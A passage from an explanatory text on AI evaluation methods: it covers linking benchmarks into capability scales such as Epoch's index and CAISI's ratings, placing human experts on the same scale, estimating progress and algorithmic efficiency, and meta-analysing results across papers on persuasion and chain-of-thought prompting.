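A single benchmark can measure progress only while scores stay well away from 0% and 100%, which is often a year or two. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Linking uses models that were tested on more than one benchmark to put the benchmarks on one scale, so that an analyst can compare models that never took the same test.

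### Linking by hand

The invented models P, Q, R and S from the section on gathering results each have scores on the Medium benchmark and one other. Adding a fixed number of percentage points predicted an impossible score of 107.5% for P on the Easy benchmark. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, avoid this problem because they have no upper limit.

P scored 80% on Medium, which is ln(80/20), or 1.39, in log-odds. If we set Medium's difficulty at 0, that is also P's ability. The other abilities are 0.85 for Q, 0.62 for S and 0.20 for R. Q and R scored 2.10 and 1.53 higher in log-odds on Easy than on Medium, so Easy's difficulty is about −1.8. P and S scored about 1.8 lower on Hard than on Medium, so Hard's difficulty is about 1.8. We can now fill in the missing scores, shown in italics.

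| Model | Ability | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| P | 1.39 | *96%* | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Q | 0.85 | 95% | 70% | *29%* | 65% |
| S | 0.62 | *92%* | 65% | 25% | 61% |
| R | 0.20 | 85% | 55% | *17%* | 52% |

The averages now rank the models as Medium does.

This depends on the shared models' scores reflecting the same ability on each benchmark. If Q and R had been trained on Easy's questions, we would underestimate its difficulty and place any model known only from its Easy score too low. Errors also build up along a chain of links. Few benchmarks have been run on models from both 2020 and 2026, so comparing those models relies on models and benchmarks from the years between. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.4.

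### The model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*

Ho and colleagues estimate all the links at once. They give each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

This is the 2PL model applied to whole benchmarks. A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a short range of capability.

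On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, with a capability of 2.65, has a predicted score of σ(2 × 0.65) = 79%. GPT-4o, with a capability of 1.77, has a predicted score of σ(2 × −0.23) = 39%. If α were 1, the predictions would be 66% and 44%, so the same difference in capability would produce a gap of 22 points instead of 40.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large values. It finishes in seconds. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 values to estimate from the 1,324 scores described earlier, or about five scores per value. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed the results very little. A straight line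 cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve.

Where a model had scores under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which somewhat favours models tested under many settings. They left out systems with scaffolds built for one benchmark, because such systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks to link them to the rest of the data and could look more capable than they are.

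### Epoch's index today

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same statistical model with continually updated data. It has grown from 147 AI models and 39 benchmarks in an early version to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

Among recent leaders, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) an index of 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) an index of 162.5. The intervals around these values extend roughly three points each way, so the index doesn't reliably rank one model above the other. Older models have much wider intervals. LLaMA-7B's ran from 66 to 101 in a fit from late 2025.

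Index values are hard to interpret without the corresponding benchmark scores. In data from Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index of 130, scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 at its high setting, with an index of 149.6 in that fit, scored 91% and 27%. Models with the same index can still score quite differently on a benchmark. Grok 3 and one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an index of 138.1 but scored 56% and 36% on OTIS Mock AIME.

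Values also shift when new data are added, even for models whose own scores haven't changed. The high setting of o3 has an index of 144.3 in one published fit and 146.8 in another. That difference equals about two months of progress at recent rates, so anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same fit.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks and include only models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two of them. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Because Epoch AI scales each domain to the general index, these values can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics but not that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming.

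The Cyber ECI adds benchmarks from outside the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes collecting about fifteen, most of which test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. On this index, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.)

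Some of the scores come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch AI expects its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias, because their results are published whether good or bad. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the index understate the gap between open and closed models.

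### How well the scale holds up

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure task length by the time people need. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85 for capability, 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone, and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models.

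The combined scale seems to carry more information than most single benchmarks. But both capability and time horizons rise steadily with release date, which inflates the agreement between them. A harder test would check whether models that score high for their release date on one measure also do so on the other.

The scale also predicts scores reasonably well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81. When it misses, it often misses in the same direction for models from the same company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These uneven abilities are behind the second component in Epoch's data. A single number can't represent them, so a small difference in the index could mislead someone choosing a model for programming.

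The placement of new benchmarks is much less certain. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a score of 2% puts a model 1.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 1% puts it 2.3 units below. A difference of one percentage point therefore changes the estimated difficulty by about 0.35 units, which is more than seven months of progress at the paper's average rate. Scores near zero also give almost no information about the slope, and if the slope were 1 instead of 2, both distances would double. Scores near 100% on saturated benchmarks cause the same uncertainty.

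Ho and colleagues identify another weakness of using averages instead of items. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Suppose a model's results imply a capability of 2.0 on one benchmark and 3.0 on another, and both are equally informative. The combined estimate is 2.5, but it rises to 2.67 if someone publishes the second benchmark as two. The effect would be smaller with the typical seven or so scores per model, but the estimate would still depend on how developers divide questions into benchmarks.

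They also looked for signs that companies had tuned their models for well-known benchmarks. They fitted the statistical model separately to nine benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements and ten that they don't, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences at least that large (the average p-value was 0.22). With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss moderate tuning, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

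### Human experts on the same scale

A capability of 2.54 would be easier to interpret if we knew where people fall on the same scale. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used human scores from published studies to add groups of people to the data as if they were AI models.

| Group | Capability | Examples of the scores behind it |
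|--|--|--|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers: 34.5% on MMLU, 88% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | One computer science PhD student: 40% on the hardest MATH problems |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | PhD-level specialists: 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Teams' combined result: 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performer | 4.53 | A three-time olympiad gold medallist: 90% on the hardest MATH problems; a top player: 90% on GeoBench |

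On this scale, the best AI models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The Lab expects them to reach the level of the top performers around October 2027.

The order of the groups looks sensible partly because the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and the first ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. These are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because the average humans had taken many of the tests that were hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Linking failed because the groups had too few benchmarks in common. The result also suggests that no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models.

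Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers' level combines a mathematician with someone good at recognising places, and the forecast's interval (May 2027 to March 2028) leaves out the uncertainty in that level. One of the committee's scores, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test result. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores. The non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

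A commenter objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab replied that its levels describe accuracy on closed technical questions and don't show that a model can replace an expert at work. The data support even that narrower reading only roughly, and the top level is too uncertain to estimate a date when models reach it.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI links item-level results instead of averages. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted a 1PL to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, which keeps the benchmarks with the most items from dominating the result.

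CAISI reports ability in points like those of chess ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1260. The gap of 460 points corresponds to

10^(460/400) = 14.1

so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. Each rating has a 95% interval of ±28 points, which gives a range of about 11 to 18 for the ratio if the errors are independent.

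The ratio applies to single tasks of a given difficulty, and the benchmark averages look much closer:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
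| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | Undefined |

Mixing easy and hard tasks explains some of this. Suppose DeepSeek has a 95% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. Multiplying its odds by 14 on every task gives chances of 99.6% and 43%, for an average of 71%. The odds ratio between the two averages is only 2.5. The variation between benchmarks arises because DeepSeek trails badly on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others, which the 1PL can't show because it gives each model a single ability.

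### The eight-month lag

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, because the model performed similarly to GPT-5, released in August 2025. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI gives several reasons to prefer its figure. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public, so developers would have had trouble training on them. CAISI also gave the models the same scaffold and controlled their token budgets. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

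These are good reasons to trust the individual scores, but the lag also depends on how CAISI combined them. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three benchmarks and by no more than seven on the other six. Two of the three, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, are the only benchmarks in the table for their domains, so they probably account for much of the lag. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the tasks. A user who only needed competition mathematics would see almost no lag. Because PortBench is private, outsiders also can't check it for wrong answers or for tasks that happen to suit one company's models.

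Sampling error matters much less than the choice of domains. The leading models gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so a sampling error of ±28 points equals only about two weeks of progress either way. Readers who see the narrow error bars on CAISI's chart could easily overlook the larger uncertainty.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why that choice matters. The July report found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In a separate fit for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, had placed the model's coding ability between that of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

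Some of the two months by which Chinese models appear to have caught up may come from a change in the benchmarks. The overall fit went from 16 benchmarks to 15 and no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. On seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives both scores, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive-Diamond (39% to 32%). Refitting both models on one fixed set of benchmarks would show how much of the gain comes from the change.

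Prompts affected the result too. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

### Reading progress from the scale

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gap of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The result doesn't depend on any one benchmark. When they refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54.

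Their line between capability and METR's results gives the time horizon in minutes as

exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 at its high setting, this is about three hours. (METR measured 2.3 hours at the medium setting.) A year's gain of 0.55 multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so it doubles every

12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months

The paper gives about five months in its main text and about four in a footnote. The formula supports four months, while five would match the slow end of the interval, 0.45 units a year.

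Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper converts this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous work or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. These forecasts assume that progress continues at the same rate and that the relationship between capability and time horizon holds far beyond the tasks used to estimate it.

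### Algorithmic efficiency

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and because they use it better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues write

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

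exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of a sixfold annual gain from algorithmic progress has a range of 1 to 50, which includes no progress, so I would not use it without the range. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The annual gain is about fourfold with k from Llama 2 (0.20) and about twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1 (0.12). Estimating k from every model with a compute figure gives a 2.7-fold gain, but this is probably too low because the method credits some algorithmic progress to compute.

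The formula also assumes that an innovation helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small training runs and 4-fold in large ones. Efficiency gains would then depend on the size of the run, so a single annual figure would not describe them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too little data to test for it.

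The compute figures are another weak point because companies rarely publish them. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

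If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the annual efficiency gain would stay the same, because only changes in b matter. If they overestimated newer models' compute by more, true progress was faster than estimated. For example, if the overestimate tripled within a year, the real gain that year would be 18-fold instead of sixfold. Epoch AI's records also include compute figures inferred from benchmark scores, such as those for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Using these figures to measure efficiency would be circular, since a model that scored well for its compute would appear to have used more than it did.

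### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the leading models' capabilities over time and estimated from the data where the lines met. The best fit put this point in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

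To test how far such a result can be trusted, they simulated data in which the true rate of progress was known. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was perfectly steady, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a reported one would raise the probability that progress had accelerated from 50% to only about 72%.

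Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis on the index, with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The break again came in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. A two-line model fit the data better than a single line on both the AIC and the BIC.

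The lines were fitted to only the 17 models that had set a new record. The program also tried 5,000 break dates, and the best of so many will usually fit better by chance than the standard penalties allow for. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may instead have sped up gradually. A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, avoids some of these problems by testing how well several kinds of curve predict data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the index, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

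Together these results make it likely that the rate has been faster since 2024, but its exact size and start date are uncertain. Newer index values also fit the faster rate. The record rose by 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

The overall record can hide differences between companies. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the second acceleration would need no special explanation, such as AI agents helping to develop new models. The data for single companies are sparse, but the argument is a warning against mistaking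 a change of leader for a change in the speed of the whole field.

### Company versions of the index

AI companies have started to use these scales in their own risk assessments. Anthropic (2026) included an internal version of Epoch's index in the system card (a published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to one set of online notes on the card, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

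According to the notes' *Overview*, progress on the internal index sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research rather than AI-driven progress. The wide range suggests that very few models came after the break.

Outside estimates of Mythos Preview differ. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the model was about on trend on Epoch's index but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. *How good is Mythos?* put the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks.

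The indices agree much better on older models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists Anthropic's values for seven models from 2024 and 2025, including 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. In Epoch AI's late 2025 fit, these three score 137.2, 142.3 and 146.8. The disagreement over Mythos Preview therefore probably comes from the newer and harder benchmarks, where the two organisations have less data in common. Anthropic would strengthen the link between the two scales by publishing scores on even a few of its internal benchmarks for models that Epoch AI has also tested.

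## Pooling results across papers

Leaderboards cover standard tests, but the evidence on many other questions about AI appears only in research papers. To find out whether a prompting method helps, or whether chatbots diagnose illnesses as well as doctors, an analyst has to combine results from many teams that each tested a few models in their own way. A meta-analysis pools these results into one estimate and measures how much they vary across papers.

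Some researchers also use the name "meta-analysis" for surveys of research practice. For example, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined how 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 had evaluated computer-generated text. AI judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an AI judge against human ratings. These counts show that researchers check AI judges too rarely, but they contain no effect to pool and don't show how accurate the judges are.

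### From a question to a set of results

A meta-analyst defines the question, searches for papers, sets rules for which ones qualify and extracts their results. The analyst then puts the effects in a common unit, pools them, examines how much they differ and looks for signs of selective publication. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) took these steps in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* to find out whether language models are more persuasive than humans.

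A meta-analysis needs a specific comparison, so Hölbling and colleagues accepted only experiments that tested messages from a model against messages from people. They searched five databases and found 112 papers after removing duplicates. They read 49 in full and kept seven, which had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 effects. Of the other 42, 38 had unsuitable methods and four lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect. The search required a form of the word "persuade" in the title, so it would have missed a paper whose title used "influence" instead.

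Inclusion rules leave room for judgement, so two people normally apply them separately. The reviewers in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) agreed on 92% of titles and abstracts but on only 77% of the papers they read in full. They had registered their rules in advance, so they couldn't adjust them to get a preferred answer.

Reviewers need a rule for extracting data from papers that report several results for the same model. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata et al., 2025) averaged the results when a paper tried several prompts. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) used the best prompt on each side of its comparison. Taking the best prompt favours the side with more prompts. If all the prompts are equally good and their scores have independent standard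 errors of two points, the best of three will beat a single prompt by about 1.7 points on average.

### Choosing an effect size

An effect size expresses each study's result in a comparable unit. If every paper reports accuracy, the difference in percentage points is the easiest to understand, but switching to log-odds can change which of two gains is larger. A rise from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 95%, but smaller in log-odds. An analyst should choose the unit before seeing which one gives the larger effect.

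The persuasion studies had no common scale. Some asked for agreement on five points, others on 101 points, and one counted how often people complied. Hölbling and colleagues therefore used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group means, M₁ and M₂, in standard deviations:

g = (1 − 3/(4n − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂)/s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups and n is the total number of participants. The term in brackets corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. If two groups totalling 100 people give average ratings of 3.4 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1, g is 0.198.

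Standardising is riskier for benchmark scores. If the analyst divides each gain by the standard deviation of the models' scores, a five-point gain could become 0.5 in one group of models and 1 in another whose scores vary half as much, even though the technique helped both groups equally.

### Pooling three results

Suppose three papers report that a technique raises accuracy by 5, 10 and 20 points, with standard errors of 2, 3 and 5.

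| Paper | Gain | Standard error | Weight, common effect | Weight, random effects |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 62% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 28% | 35% |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 10% | 25% |
| Pooled gain (standard error) | | | 7.9 (1.6) | 10.5 (3.7) |

A *common-effect* model assumes that the technique has one true gain and that the papers' results differ only through sampling error. Each result y, with standard error s, has weight w = 1/s². The pooled gain is Σwy/Σw = 7.9, and its standard error is 1/√Σw = 1.6.

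To check that assumption, the analyst calculates

Q = Σw(y − 7.9)² = 8.4

If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would average one less than the number of papers, which is 2 here. A value this large would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The excess gives the usual measure of *heterogeneity*, the variation between the studies' true effects:

I² = (Q − 2)/Q = 76%

A *random-effects* model assumes that the true gain varies from study to study and estimates its average. It needs the variance of the true gains, τ². The method of DerSimonian and Laird, two American statisticians, obtains it from the same excess:

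τ² = (Q − 2) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 30.6

The true gains therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Each weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²). Because τ² is the same for all three papers and larger than any of their sampling variances, the weights move closer together. The paper with the 20-point gain now gets a quarter of the total weight, which raises the pooled gain to 10.5 points. The standard error more than doubles because three papers are a small sample of the settings where someone might use the technique.

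Papers on AI use different models, tasks and prompts, so a single true effect is rarely plausible and the random-effects model is usually the better choice. Its 95% interval, 3.2 to 17.8, describes only the average gain. The true gain in a new setting could be roughly anywhere from −3 to 24. The interval for the average is also too narrow, because it is calculated as if τ² were known. The Hartung–Knapp method, a common correction for small numbers of studies, widens it to between −7 and 28, so these three papers don't establish that the technique helps.

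The same distinction matters for the persuasion result. Hölbling and colleagues found a pooled g of 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09, I² = 76%), so models and people were about equally persuasive on average. But a rough calculation from these figures gives a range of about −0.2 to 0.25 for the true effects in individual settings, so one side probably has a real advantage in some of them.

### Explaining heterogeneity

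I² is a share of the variation and doesn't measure its size. If the three invented papers had tested a hundred times as many items, their standard errors would be a tenth as large and I² would rise to 99.8%, though the gains would still be 5, 10 and 20. Large benchmarks therefore almost always push I² towards 100%. The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is a better measure of how much a result depends on the setting.

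Analysts look for the causes of heterogeneity by comparing subgroups or by regressing the effects on features of the studies, called moderators. Hölbling and colleagues tested three: the model, the topic and whether the persuader could hold a conversation. None was significant alone, but a regression with all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that regression, the older GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models. It estimated six numbers from 12 effects, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise.

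Comparing subgroups from different studies can be misleading, even with more data. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* pooled 28 evaluations of open-ended diagnosis and found an accuracy of 65% for GPT-3.5 and 56% for the newer GPT-4. This is probably because researchers tested the two models on different cases. Comparisons within a paper avoid this problem because both models answer the same questions.

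### Selective publication

Researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. This affects small studies most, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. If only significant results are published, the less precise studies will report larger effects. Egger's test checks for this pattern by regressing the effects on their standard errors.

The three invented gains lie on a straight line, with each gain equal to five times its standard error, minus five. Extended to a study with no sampling error, the line predicts a loss of five points. Three papers are too few to prove anything, and analysts usually want at least ten before they run the test. But the example shows a weakness of random-effects pooling, which gives more weight than fixed-effect pooling does to imprecise studies, the ones that selective publication distorts most.

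Another method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side of the distribution, adds mirror images of studies on the other side and pools the results again. For persuasion, Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.018, while trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. With 12 effects and this much heterogeneity, neither method is decisive.

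Both tests are harder to interpret for benchmarks. A paper's standard error depends mostly on the number of items, and small benchmarks are often the difficult, expert-written ones. A technique might help more on hard questions, which would produce the same pattern as selective publication. Authors can also choose which datasets or prompts to report within a paper, and a test that compares papers may not detect this.

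### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Sprague and colleagues carried out the best-known pooled analysis of a prompting technique. They studied chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By 2024 researchers were using it for almost everything, though most of the evidence came from mathematics. Whether the prompt helps on other tasks is now largely a historical question, because reasoning models work through problems without being instructed to.

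The researchers took all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. They read these to find comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering on the same model and dataset. They excluded models tuned for chain of thought, systems with outside tools, and methods that run a model several times per question. This left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

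Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response.

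The study averaged results within papers instead of weighting them by precision, so it is a meta-analysis of effects without the statistical model described above. The contrast between mathematics and other tasks is large enough to be credible anyway, but the 0.7-point difference on other tasks is too small to rely on, since picking the best prompt could easily create or hide a difference of that size. The study included papers whether or not chain of thought was their main subject, which is a strength because researchers have less reason to suppress an incidental comparison than one their paper depends on.

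### Automated extraction

Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, automated most of this work. Their program scanned more than 300,000 papers and picked out tables with results for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4o then extracted the dataset, prompt, number of worked examples, metric and score, using the rest of the paper to fill in details. The resulting database, LLMEvalDB, has 18,127 records from 1,737 papers.

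Two doctoral students checked 40 records. The model name and metric were always right, the score was right 98.8% of the time, and the dataset name and number of examples were each right 95% of the time. The prompting method was right only 86.3% of the time, and with so few records the true figure could be from about 72% to 94%. If errors in different fields are independent, about 77% of records are right in all six fields. The prompting method matters most for comparing prompts, but it is missing from 30% of the records, apparently because the papers didn't report it.

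Park and colleagues report that the program saved more than 93% of the effort. Experts took almost eight minutes per table, or about 350 hours for all 2,694 tables, while the program ran in a day for under $500. A day is about 7% of 350 hours, so the percentage seems to compare machine time with human time. The saving in human labour alone would be larger once the program exists, but the 93% figure does not include the work of building it.

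The database reproduced the main result for mathematics and symbolic tasks, as these average gains in percentage points show:

| Tasks | Sprague and colleagues | Park and colleagues, all papers | Park and colleagues, peer-reviewed papers |
|--|--|--|--|
| Mathematics | 12.3 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Logic | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The manual study's gain on logic did not reappear in the database, where the difference was small and not significant after correcting for the number of tests. This may be because the four models in the database needed less help with logic than the wider range of models in the manual study. The two analyses probably share some papers, so their agreement on mathematics is partly a check on the extraction and only partly new evidence about prompting.

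Park and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt helped noticeably with programming and with tasks that involve images or sound, but only modestly with mathematics. When models reasoned step by step, adding examples raised scores by a median of 3.0 points, and using more examples rather than fewer raised them by 3.1. The researchers infer that having examples matters more than how many there are. Unless the second comparison includes prompts with no examples, it suggests the opposite, since extra examples brought a further gain.

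About 31% of the cases in which either technique lowered scores involved expert knowledge, more than any other characteristic. To interpret this figure, we need to know what share of all the datasets require expert knowledge. If that share is also 31%, the techniques are no more likely to lower scores on these tasks than on others.

Automated extraction works much less well when the program can't read tables. Park and colleagues used the papers' LaTeX source files, which preserve tables, while Yang and colleagues converted PDFs to text. Yang and colleagues' program agreed with human readers 89% of the time on whether a paper had checked its AI judge against people, which is good enough for surveying practices. But a pooled estimate needs the individual comparisons, and the program found only 4.3 per paper, while people found 13.9. Yang and colleagues went back to extracting the comparisons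 manually.

In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) automated all the steps from the search to the final report. They gave their system the persuasion question and compared its answer with that of the human analysis, which two of them had helped to produce. The system found five of the seven human-selected studies and added three others, one of which was irrelevant according to the lead author of the human analysis.

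The system's pooled effect was 0.143, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23, while the human analysts found 0.02. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the difference is within 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers used for reanalyses, but that tolerance is larger than either estimate. Readers would conclude from the human analysis that models and people are equally persuasive on average, but from the automated one that models are more persuasive. The system is useful for finding candidate studies, but a person should still check each study and its extracted effect.

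### Pooled accuracy in medical diagnosis

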